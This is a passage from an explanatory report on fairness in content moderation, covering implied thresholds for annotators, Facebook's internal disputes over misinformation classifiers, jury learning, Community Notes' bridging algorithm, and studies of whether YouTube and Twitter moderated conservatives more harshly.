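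Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one condition over the others, and concluded that, outside the two special cases, people can always raise a natural objection that the scores are biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this overstates the problem, because the theorems mostly show conflicts between criteria that were already flawed. The mathematics doesn't settle that disagreement, but it does mean that a critic who finds one unequal measure has not yet shown that a platform favours a side.

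### Judging the annotators

Human annotators do not produce scores, so Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to estimate the thresholds annotators apply. An expert in the written policy first gives the correct answer for a sample of posts. Comparing the annotators' labels with these answers gives their error rates for each group.

The theory imagines that an annotator weighs up the evidence in a post and arrives at a single number, called the signal. The annotator labels the post as violating if the signal is above a personal cut-off, k. Signals from acceptable posts follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one. Signals from violating posts follow a curve of the same shape centred on d′, which measures how well the annotator can tell the two apart. The error rates are enough to find both numbers:

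k = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and d′ = k − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on the first bell curve with a share q of the curve below it. The implied threshold also depends on the base rate:

1 / (1 + ((1 − b) / b) × exp(d′²/2 − k × d′)).

Suppose annotators had made the decisions about groups A and B. Error rates of 2 and 25 percent give a k of 2.05 and a d′ of 2.73 for both groups. The implied threshold for removing a post is then a 21 percent probability of violation for A and 36 percent for B. The annotators pass the test of separation but fail the one proposed by Bakalar and colleagues, because their threshold is lower for A.

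If a missed violation is as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold should be 50 percent for both. With the same d′, the annotators would remove about 29 of A's posts and 65 of B's. They would miss 42 percent of A's violations and 32 percent of B's, and wrongly remove 0.6 percent of A's acceptable posts and 1.2 percent of B's.

Bakalar and colleagues prefer this result to equal error rates for two reasons. First, equalising error rates normally means being more lenient to the group with more violations, as if its violations did less harm. Second, error rates depend on how many easily classified posts a group writes. If group A's members wrote another 960 birthday greetings, which no system would remove, their false positive rate would fall from 2 to 1 percent even if the platform treated their other posts the same. A group's members could exploit this by flooding a platform with obvious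 harassment. The system would catch nearly all of it, the group's false negative rate would fall, and a platform that had to keep those rates equal would need to be more lenient with the group's other posts.

However, with the 50 percent threshold in this example, annotators need a signal of 2.53 to remove one of A's posts but only 2.26 to remove one of B's. They would remove B's posts on weaker evidence because other people on B's side break the rule more often. That is statistical discrimination, like a bank judging an applicant by the average of a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept using group membership when it makes estimates more accurate, and the COMPAS figures for women are a good argument for doing so. Using group membership is much harder to accept for political viewpoints, since the appeal of a single rule is that an author's politics should not matter.

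Better evidence reduces this problem. If a rule concerns only the text, two identical posts either both violate it or both comply, so someone who understands the text perfectly gains nothing from knowing which side wrote it. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less from a single-threshold standard, overall and within each group. A platform that wants to apply one rule to every viewpoint should therefore improve accuracy before it considers using the author's side as evidence.

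Signal detection theory fits badly when posts fall into three types: clearly acceptable, clearly violating and ambiguous. It can also fail to reveal that an annotator is careless about one side's posts, because carelessness and hard-to-judge posts both lower d′.

Outsiders usually can't measure implied thresholds, because they don't have a platform's scores or its experts' answers. They can still test for separation with their own labels, as researchers have done on YouTube and Twitter.

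### The dispute inside Facebook

Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that Facebook employees disagreed about these standards in practice. The company's Responsible AI team had built Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare a model's accuracy for different groups of users. Its guidelines offered four definitions of fairness and advice on when to use each. Using the tool was largely optional, and nobody enforced the advice.

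According to the documentation's case study on misinformation and political ideology, a fair model need not affect conservatives and liberals equally. If conservatives post a larger share of misinformation ("as judged by public consensus," in Hao's summary), the model should flag a larger share of their content. The same applies to liberals if they post more.

Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president of global public policy, took the opposite view. After Republicans began to complain of bias in 2016, the team started reviewing how misinformation models affected conservatives. It grouped users by traits that Facebook had recorded or inferred, such as whether they engaged with conservative pages. When a model affected conservatives more than liberals, the team blocked its launch and demanded changes.

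A former researcher told Hao about one such case, which involved a detector for false medical claims. Anti-vaccine campaigns were reaching clearly fewer people because of it, but the policy team refused to approve it until its developers evened out its effects on the two sides. The researcher thought this change would have left the model with no effect on the problem.

To meet such a demand in the example with groups A and B, the platform would have to reduce B's removals from 78 to 49 by leaving up 29 more of B's posts. Only about 18 of the 78 removed posts were acceptable, so at least 11 of the 29 would be violations. If the platform chose the 29 at random, about 22 would be violations.

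The account of the blocked detector comes from one unnamed person. Newspapers had reported several other cases in which Kaplan's team at Facebook weakened or stopped projects. A spokesperson for the team denied that there was a pattern and said the reports had mischaracterised individual instances. The spokesperson would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

An earlier version of Hao's article wrongly suggested that Kaplan had used Fairness Flow. In the corrected version, Hao reports that members of Kaplan's team used an idea of fairness that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines when they asked for models to be retrained. Many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so the policy team was often not defying existing guidance.

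An internal Facebook memo from December 2020, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, supports part of Hao's account. The departing employee who wrote it claimed that the public policy and communications teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. In the United States, when the policy team stepped in over penalties for repeatedly sharing misinformation, it seemed to do so almost exclusively for conservative publishers. One reason was that staff considered some publishers "sensitive" or likely to retaliate.

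Senators later asked whether Facebook ever considered political repercussions when it applied those penalties. Meta replied in writing that its policies govern such decisions and that it tries to draft them so that reviews are objective, but it did not answer yes or no.

The cost formula also doesn't limit which costs a platform may count. If wrongly removing a powerful publisher's post causes more trouble for the company, a manager who fears retaliation could count that trouble as a higher cost and use it to justify a more lenient threshold. The formula supports equal treatment of viewpoints only if the platform counts harm to the people who write and read posts and leaves out the damage that a politician could do to its business.

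The policy team had some basis for concern, since a large gap between the two sides is a good reason to check whether the people who label misinformation lean one way. The team could have asked for that check, which would have been compatible with the Fairness Flow guidance. But demanding that the gap disappear before launch means assuming that both sides post equal amounts of misinformation, or that it doesn't matter if they don't.

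### When the rule itself favours a side

The main objection to this approach is that it takes the rule and the labels as given. If a policy covers insults from side A but not equally harsh ones from side B, every removed post still breaks the policy as written, so an auditor who measured implied thresholds would find nothing wrong. Comparing annotators with an expert would not reveal the problem either, because the expert applies the same policy.

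Bakalar and colleagues answer that this is a separate question. They divide fairness into three levels:

- Product fairness concerns the system's goals and how it should weigh the interests of different people.
- Policy fairness concerns the written rules, including whether they take account of what particular groups experience.
- Implementation fairness concerns whether classifiers and annotators apply those rules, and the chosen balance of costs, in the same way to everyone.

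The implied threshold tests only implementation. If an audit finds no problem in the implementation but people still have good reason to complain, the company should look at its policy or the product. Separating these levels also helps send complaints to the right people. An engineer can correct a classifier that misreads a group's posts, but cannot decide which insults a policy should cover.

Some recent political complaints seem to concern implementation. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that restrictions affected the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate in the autumn of 2026, and that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Fixing such errors does not require rewriting a policy. Three cases are too few to show whether the errors affect one political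 side more often.

Bakalar and colleagues give a reasonable answer, but it leaves the hardest part of the political dispute without a test. They offer formulas for implementation and leave policy to discussion among experts and the people affected. A company could therefore publish an excellent audit of its classifiers while its critics were objecting to the policy, which the audit never examined. Advocates of a single rule need to defend the rule as well as its application. They could start by rewriting borderline posts to attack the other side and checking whether the policy treats both versions the same way. This would expose a one-sided list of insults, though people may disagree about which insults are equally harsh.

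Applying one rule to every viewpoint works less well for misinformation, because a false claim on one side may have no counterpart on the other. The Fairness Flow guidance relied on public consensus to decide what was false, which is a weak standard for political disputes because the public may be divided or wrong. The medical detector was an easier case, since researchers can test claims about vaccines without asking what either side believes.

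Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same difficulty in criminal justice. Police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor offence, so a model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk from Black defendants. They see no easy solution, but note that many analysts predict arrests for violent crime instead, believing that these are less distorted. A platform could similarly begin with rules where people from both sides agree about most examples, such as a rule against direct threats, and be more cautious about automatic removal where the labels are in dispute.

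## Fairness to a platform's own user groups and their ideas of offence

A platform that automatically removes only the posts nearly everyone condemns still has to decide about the rest. Users of a football forum, a support group for abuse survivors and a newspaper's comment section may judge the same insult differently, and members of each may disagree among themselves. Binns and colleagues focused their 2017 paper on this disagreement. They were interested in groups of users who share norms of offence, a common sense of which speech is unacceptable. Such a group may exist on only one platform and need not match any legal category or political party.

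They argue that no classifier can be neutral between norms of offence, because its labels come from particular people. Even if a community agreed on every label, its standards might later change, and the classifier would still apply the old ones. The problem is worse when the labels come from another community. The New York Times, for example, was using Perspective to moderate comments on its articles, although the tool had grown partly out of research on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

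Binns and colleagues offer no formula for how far a classifier must reflect each viewpoint, and they don't think every community has to accommodate every norm. Some communities may legitimately want a uniform norm, as when a "safe space" forbids speech that other places allow. A community that wants more diversity should find out why people with the less common norm leave. It should aim for fewer false positives if they leave because moderators remove too much, and fewer false negatives if they leave because of offensive comments.

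This standard may be too flexible. A forum whose members enjoy insulting outsiders also has a uniform norm, and Binns and colleagues give no test for when such a norm stops being legitimate.

### The experiment with men's and women's labels

Besides measuring one classifier against each group's labels, researchers can train a separate classifier on each group's labels and compare the results.

Binns and colleagues tried both with the 100,000 Wikipedia comments described earlier, each rated by ten workers. Some workers had stated their gender, so the team could separate men's ratings from women's. For each comment that both men and women had rated, they drew ten ratings at random from the men, ten from the women, or ten from a mixture, and averaged them. They made 30 training sets this way, ten of each kind, and trained one classifier on each. They then tested the classifiers on new comments,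 using men's, women's and mixed labels in turn as the correct answers.

The men and women rated comments somewhat differently. Agreement was 0.468 among women and 0.494 among men on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Binns and colleagues also report that women found the comments slightly less toxic on average.

The classifiers found 42 to 43 percent of the comments that women had labelled toxic, compared with 46 to 47 percent of those that men had labelled toxic. The lower true positive rate for women means that the classifiers missed a larger share of the comments women found toxic. Binns and colleagues conclude instead that the classifiers produced more false positives by women's standards, and so were more likely to flag speech women found acceptable. That does not follow from these rates, as the full results in their appendix,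 converted here into error rates, show.

| Classifiers trained on | Toxic comments missed: women's labels | Toxic comments missed: men's labels | Acceptable comments flagged: women's labels | Acceptable comments flagged: men's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's labels | 57.3% | 53.3% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Men's labels | 58.0% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Mixed labels | 54.8% | 50.2% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

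The false positive rate was higher on women's labels by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, a difference that Binns and colleagues themselves treat as negligible for the single-gender classifiers. The miss rate was higher by 4 to 4.6 points. If these classifiers were unfair to women's norms, it was mainly because they missed comments that women wanted flagged. A platform that believed the paper's conclusion might raise its threshold, which would make the classifiers miss more of these comments.

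The table also suggests that the gap has little to do with whose labels trained the classifier. Classifiers trained on women's labels found only 0.7 points more of the comments women considered toxic than those trained on men's labels, and the classifiers trained on women's labels still matched men's labels better than women's. If the gap arose because men's norms outweighed women's in the training data, training on women's labels should have helped much more.

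A simpler explanation is that the women's labels were harder to predict. Women agreed with each other less, and they made up 28.6 percent of the workers, compared with 55.6 percent for men. The team drew ratings with replacement, so it could pick the same one more than once. If only three women had rated a comment, its "ten" women's ratings were repeats of those three, and a single unusual opinion could change the average. The experiment is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about gender, and Binns and colleagues present it that way.

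### How annotators' politics affect labels

Political beliefs are another likely source of different norms. *Annotators with Attitudes* describes two studies of how such beliefs affect labels. In the first, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a set that measured resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

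More conservative participants rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was stronger, at −0.57, for participants who scored high on the questions about racial resentment. People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the same posts as more racist (0.53). But conservatives rated the swearing as more offensive than liberals did (0.17). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so politics accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in racism ratings of the anti-Black posts and about 3 percent of the variation in offence at swearing.

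A platform can't correct for its annotators' politics by making the classifier stricter or more lenient overall. If most of its annotators were conservative, the classifier would need to be stricter about prejudice and more lenient about swearing to match what a balanced group would have chosen.

In the second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racial resentment, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. This suggests that the tool was closer to the norms of the high-resentment annotators, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this comparison a pilot.

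Both studies asked people for their own opinions. Platforms usually give annotators a detailed policy, which probably reduces the effect of the annotators' politics, but it did not prevent the dialect errors found in several datasets. Replacing the annotators with language models may not solve the problem either, since Gajewska and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's labels also depend on the viewpoint it is told to take.

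An obvious remedy is to mix annotators with different politics. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a related task. Paid workers decided whether posts were political, believing they were moderating a real website that banned political content. The posts came from accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency had used to influence American politics. Two of the researchers had already decided which posts were political.

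Individual workers correctly judged 83 to 84 percent of posts from accounts aimed at conservatives, but only 69 to 73 percent of posts from accounts aimed at liberals. The worker's own party made no significant difference. The make-up of a team did seem to matter, since the odds of a correct decision were more than twice as high for politically mixed teams as for uniform ones.

The results for teams call for caution. Teams used a "one-yes" rule, which labels a post political if at least one member does. This rule should find at least as many political posts as an average member would find alone. Yet the reported share of political posts found was 67 to 69 percent for individuals and only 35 to 41 percent for teams. The number of participants is also inconsistent. The researchers recruited 627 workers and excluded 190 who did not consent, which leaves at most 437, but they report results for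 468. Mixed teams may well be better, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Experts could also settle the correct answers in this experiment from a definition of politics, which is not possible when people disagree about what is offensive.

### Choosing a jury

Using a mix of annotators changes whose labels enter the data, but most training methods then combine the labels by majority vote or averaging. A minority that consistently finds a certain kind of comment offensive can be outvoted every time. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose keeping the annotators separate and letting the operator decide whose judgement counts.

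Their model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. It combines a representation of the text with the annotator's groups and past ratings, much as a film service predicts which films a customer will like. The operator then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, or six conservatives and six liberals. The program fills the seats with suitable annotators at random, predicts each one's rating without showing them the comment, and takes the average. It repeats this for 100 juries of the same composition and uses the median result.

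Suppose the model expects group A to give a comment an average toxicity of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and group B to give it 0.7. The platform removes comments that average more than 1. With six jurors from each group, the average is

(6 × 1.5 + 6 × 0.7) / 12 = 1.1,

and the platform removes the comment. With four jurors from A and eight from B, the average is 0.97 and the comment stays up. Gordon and colleagues' program can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, which here is two seats. A user whose post was removed could learn from this how far the decision depended on the choice of jurors.

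The team trained its model on 107,620 comments, each labelled by five people from a pool of 17,280. Two annotators rating the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 35.9 percent of the time. A standard classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points. The difference was 0.81 points for a version of the team's model given only each annotator's group memberships, and 0.61 for the full model.

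Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, not about their race, gender or politics. This is a problem for any plan to represent "women's norms" or "conservatives' norms" with a single set of labels, because people in these groups often disagree. The jury model allows for this disagreement by predicting each person's judgement separately, but the operator still selects jurors by group.

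The full jury model reduced a large difference in error between groups. The standard classifier was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, and the jury model lowered these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and 16 of the designs were usable. The original dataset's annotators were 74 percent white, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked. These juries reversed an average of 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had also divided the original annotators. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there was no agreed standard for judging whether the new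 decisions were better.

A jury's makeup can also change with the subject of a post. One of the paper's examples keeps six permanent seats and gives the other six to women when a post concerns sexual harassment, or to Black jurors when it concerns racism. This gives more weight to people who are likely to recognise an attack, but the operator must also decide what each post is about and which group has the most relevant experience.

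Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that if an operator selects racist jurors, deliberately or not, the classifier will be racist. They argue that existing classifiers also have a jury, though nobody chose it, and that an explicit choice is easier to criticise. They want platforms to publish each jury's composition and let the people affected challenge it. They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions.

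A published jury may not persuade the people who lose. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions that they were told came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than either juries or algorithms, though the team had expected juries to rate well too. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. The juries were described as real users who deliberated together. A simulated jury has features of both a jury and an algorithm, so people may be even less willing to accept its decisions.

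### Bridging, or looking for agreement across a divide

Jury learning needs annotators who have stated their groups and an operator to decide how to combine them. Bridging avoids both requirements by inferring people's viewpoints from their ratings and favouring content that people with different viewpoints approve of. Its best-known use is Community Notes, in which volunteers write short explanatory notes on misleading posts and rate each other's. Twitter, now X, began testing the system as Birdwatch in January 2021.

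An early version showed a note if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful. A large group with similar opinions could therefore get its notes shown without anyone else's support. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it. A rating is 1 if user u found note n helpful and 0 if not. The program tries to predict every rating with the formula

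r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the user's leniency compared with other raters.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, each a single number. Their product raises the prediction when both have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.
- iₙ is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for everything else. It is the note's score.

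The program calculates viewpoints from the table of ratings, without being given a definition of a viewpoint. It adjusts its numbers, including one for each rater's viewpoint, until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, a technique called matrix factorization. People who keep approving of the same notes and rejecting the same others get similar viewpoint numbers. In the 2022 version, a note appeared under a tweet if the note's score was at least 0.40.

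In an invented example, left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, μ is 0.4, and all raters are equally lenient. Two notes each get 100 ratings.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 41 of 50 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 41 of 50 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 82% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
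| Note's score, iₙ | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Shown under the 84 percent rule | yes | no |
| Shown under bridging | no | yes |

For note A, the prediction has to be 1 for left-wing raters and 0 for right-wing raters. A viewpoint of −0.5 and a score of 0.10 give exactly these values, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. The 90 votes from the left count for no more than the 10 from the right, because all 90 give the same information about the note.

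When only one side has rated a note, its approval could reflect either quality or shared politics. The program divides the approval between these two explanations by penalising large numbers. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of iₙ but only 0.03 times the square of fₙ, which favours explaining approval by viewpoint. If left-wing raters approve of a note by 0.5 more than μ predicts, the exact explanation with the smallest penalty attributes about 0.42 to viewpoint and 0.08 to the note itself. The note therefore stays hidden until people on the other side also rate it. Wojcik and colleagues chose this setting because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

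The program also removes some raters. It runs once to give provisional verdicts, drops raters who matched fewer than 66 percent of those verdicts, and runs again. Together with a similar test for people who write notes, this removed about half of the raters. The filter is meant to exclude careless or malicious users, but it may also exclude people whose unusual norms lead them to disagree with the verdicts often.

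Surveys of Twitter users supported the method. In a survey in late 2021, people who saw notes selected by the method were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the 84 percent rule. The effect was 26 percent in a second survey in 2022, which included some notes with scores too low for public display. In the first survey, Democrats found the new method's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans found them ten points more helpful. Wojcik and colleagues worked at Twitter. They also used the first survey to choose the method, so the second gives a better idea of its effect.

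### Community Notes in use

On X, a note still needs ratings from enough contributors "from different points of view" before it becomes public. The company publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. People have often complained that the process is slow, and X responded in November 2025 by announcing a trial of a new scoring method, according to a public comment published that December by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

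Meta introduced a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta's *Community Notes*, last updated in September 2026, explains that a note needs approval from people who have disagreed in their past ratings, and that a contributor's ratings count only after the first ten. The system is fully available only in the United States, though Meta has begun testing it in 16 Latin American countries. Meta says it is still working out how best to share information about how different viewpoints affect the notes, so outsiders can check less than they can on X.

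Neither system removes posts. On Meta's platforms, a note doesn't reduce the reach of the post it corrects, and the company still enforces its separate content rules. Waiting for broad agreement is therefore safer than it would be in ordinary moderation, because without a note a misleading post stays uncorrected, whereas failing to remove a post may leave a threat in place.

Waiting for agreement also lets either side block a note. In the simplified example, the score is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.4. Even if every left-wing rater approves, at least 60 percent of right-wing raters must approve for the score to reach 0.40. An organised group on one side could therefore keep an accurate note hidden.

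People have tried to do this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had earned "helpful" status, but lost it after about 24 hours. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by that channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but other ratings could have changed the note's status.

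A platform could apply the same bridging formula to offence by asking users whether a comment is unacceptable and removing only comments that people with different viewpoints condemn. This would stop one political side from using complaints to silence the other. But it would do little to protect a small group that is spread across both sides and whose norms differ from both. If its members make up 5 percent of the raters on each side, they could all condemn a comment without changing its score much.

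### Finding groups that nobody declares

Binns and colleagues suggest clustering users or looking at their behaviour to find groups with shared norms. They also expect that platforms can divide users into segments for their own analysis.

Clustering users by their ratings comes closest to the aim because it groups people who agree about what is acceptable. A program can measure how often each pair of users gave the same comment the same rating, then group similar users. But this method only covers users who rate comments, and the groups depend on which comments they rated. If most of those comments are about elections, the program will probably find political camps, even if users disagree most about jokes or swearing.

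Behaviour covers more people, because nearly everyone follows accounts, joins forums or shares posts. Facebook's policy team, for example, identified conservatives partly by the pages they engaged with. But behaviour is indirect evidence of norms. A user may follow a politician to argue with them, and two members of the same gardening forum may be offended by different things.

Platform segments are easy to use because the company already has them. It might compare new members with long-standing ones, or one forum with another. On Reddit, many forums have their own norms, and Binns and colleagues note that users, staff and executives often argue about which posts to allow. But companies usually create segments for other purposes, so the people in a segment such as "daily users" may share no norms.

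Polis, an online tool for public consultations that Wojcik and colleagues describe, sorts users into opinion clusters and promotes statements that are popular in all of them. Community Notes instead places users along a continuous line, which avoids drawing boundaries between groups but still requires a decision about how many lines to use. Wojcik and colleagues used one because adding a second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. That is a reasonable basis for the choice when predicting the average rating, but less reasonable when testing whether a small group has different norms, since a group that gives few of the ratings can have little effect on the average error.

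The main objection to all of these methods is that whoever defines the groups can decide the result. Suppose a platform with 400 users removes a comment only if a majority in every group finds it offensive. Half the users are left-wing and half are right-wing, and half of each side joined recently.

| | Long-standing members offended | New members offended | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70% |
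| Right-wing | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 55% |
| Both sides together | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |

If the platform groups users by politics, a majority on each side is offended and the platform removes the comment. If it groups them by how long they have been members, most new members are not offended and the comment stays up. The users and their opinions are the same in both cases, so an operator who already knew the opinions could pick the grouping that gave the desired result.

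Defenders of these methods can reply that doing without groups is also a choice. A simple majority vote would remove the comment because 62.5 percent of users are offended, and would ignore the new members. A platform can at least choose its groups before it sees the results, publish its reasons, and repeat the audit with several other groupings. If, under every reasonable grouping, a classifier misses far more of what one group finds offensive, the finding doesn't depend on how the platform chose its groups. When the result changes with the grouping, as it does here, the platform has to explain why new members deserve a separate say, and it can't get that reason from a clustering program.

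## Do unequal removal rates show political bias?

Political side is the most disputed way to group a platform's users. In *It Isn't Your Imagination* (Quillette, 2019), the researcher Richard Hanania compared suspensions and concluded that Twitter treated conservatives more harshly than liberals. Schemmel's *STUDY* (2021) reported a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, which found that platforms had censored Republican members of Congress 54 times as often as Democrats. People who accuse platforms of bias against conservatives treat the gap itself as evidence.

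Opponents of the bias claim think the gap reflects what people post. Techdirt's *Does Twitter Have An Anti-Conservative Bias, Or Just An Anti-Nazi Bias?* (2019) gave that reply to Hanania in its title. The question came back in 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples of "technology platform censorship". Macpherson's *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (2025), written for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, reviewed eight years of research and found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more because of their views. She concluded that where platforms did remove more conservative content, they did so because it broke the rules more often.

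Both sides can accept the same raw removal rates but disagree about what would happen if an auditor compared only posts that were equally bad under the rules. The gap should disappear in that comparison if conduct explains it, and some of it should remain if bias does.

### Comments on YouTube

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, made this comparison for YouTube comments. They started with comments collected in January 2018 from videos that Snopes or PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, had examined. In June they collected the comments again and treated any that were missing as moderated. Of the 84,068 comments, which came from 258 videos on 91 channels, about 3.2 percent had disappeared.

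Jiang and colleagues assigned each video a political leaning based on its publisher's website. They used scores from an earlier project, which had matched registered American voters to their Twitter accounts and scored websites from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). They called a video right-leaning if its publisher scored above zero.

On right-leaning videos, 4.20 percent of comments disappeared, compared with 2.35 percent on left-leaning videos. But the comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and more often contained claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

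To allow for such differences, the team used propensity scores. A propensity score here is the estimated probability that a comment belongs to a right-leaning video, given everything else the researchers measured about the comment and the video. Suppose two comments both score 0.6, but one comes from a right-leaning video and the other from a left-leaning one. They may not be alike in every respect, but across many such pairs the measured differences should even out. The team matched each comment with the two on the other side that had the closest scores, using four kinds of control:

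- Wording: whether the comment contained words from eight categories, including swearing, laughter and names of American places.
- Engagement: the video's views, likes and dislikes.
- Extremeness: whether the publisher's score was beyond 0.5 in either direction.
- Misinformation: whether fact-checkers had rated the video true, and whether the comment came before or after they did.

After matching, the estimated removal rates were 2.52 percent for right-leaning videos and 2.51 percent for left-leaning ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points. If the matching worked, any remaining gap was at most about 7 percent of the average removal rate.

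The same three researchers restated the result formally in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (2020). They rejected independence because the raw rates differed, but found no reason to reject separation after adding the controls.

### Controls that could carry bias

A strict test of separation requires someone to judge each comment against YouTube's rules, but nobody had done this for these 84,068 comments. The study used controls instead, so its finding depends on whether the factors it controlled for are legitimate reasons to remove a comment.

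Controlling for misinformation mattered a great deal because, in the matched data, 3.32 percent of comments under false videos disappeared, compared with 1.17 percent under true ones. If fact-checkers were harsher on conservative videos, controlling for their verdicts would make the effect of that bias look justified. Jiang and colleagues tested this by counting conservative videos rated "mostly true" as true, and the left-right result stayed the same. When they also counted those rated "half true", comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear than matched comments under left-leaning ones. The result therefore holds if fact-checkers were slightly biased, but not if they were heavily biased. The team did not endorse the claim that fact-checkers were biased.

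Fact-checkers also choose which claims to examine. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) studied two large American organisations and found that the false statements they had checked were more likely to favour Republicans, while the true ones were more likely to favour Democrats. This pattern could come from the claims that politicians' supporters make or from the fact-checkers' choices about which claims to check.

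Extremeness is harder to defend as a control. The score is based on who shares a website, and a channel that only Republicans share has not broken any rule. Because the dataset had more extreme channels on the right than on the left, stricter moderation of comments on extreme channels would affect the right more, and this control would hide that. Lowering the cut-off for "extreme" from 0.5 to 0.3 also produced a significant left-right difference of 0.37 points. Jiang and colleagues considered it too small to matter in practice, but it is about 15 percent of the average removal rate.

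A channel's opponents can organise to dislike its videos and report the comments underneath. If those reports led to removals, the number of dislikes would explain the removals statistically without justifying them.

The team had chosen its eight word categories because they predicted removal in a preliminary test. The categories included swearing and slurs, as one would expect, but also words such as "mayor" and "Texas", which YouTube does not forbid. If moderators had removed comments for using one side's favourite vocabulary, this method could have led the team to control for that vocabulary.

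The study also measured the political leaning of the video, which is weak evidence of the commenter's own leaning, since many people who comment on a conservative video may be there to attack it. The researchers could not tell whether YouTube, the video's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The left-right result held when they simulated commenters deleting up to half of the missing comments themselves, but they assumed the same share on both sides. A video's owner may well delete comments that disagree with the video. The data also excluded any comment that YouTube's software blocked before the first snapshot.

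The study is a convincing answer to people who infer bias from the raw gap in removal rates, because the gap disappeared under plausible assumptions. It is weaker evidence that YouTube treated both sides equally, because several of those assumptions are themselves disputed.

### Suspensions on Twitter

A study of Twitter accounts published in Nature in October 2024 found a larger gap. As Mosleh (2024) describes in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, the team identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the #Trump2020 users and 4.5 percent of the #VoteBidenHarris2020 users, a ratio of 4.4.

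The researchers also looked at the news sites these people had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, divided equally among mainstream, highly partisan and fake news. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that, because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the team also used ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between the parties, and then looked at the Republicans' ratings alone. The median Trump supporter in the sample had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter, based on the balanced panel's ratings. Trump supporters had also shared far more of these links based on the Republicans' ratings alone.

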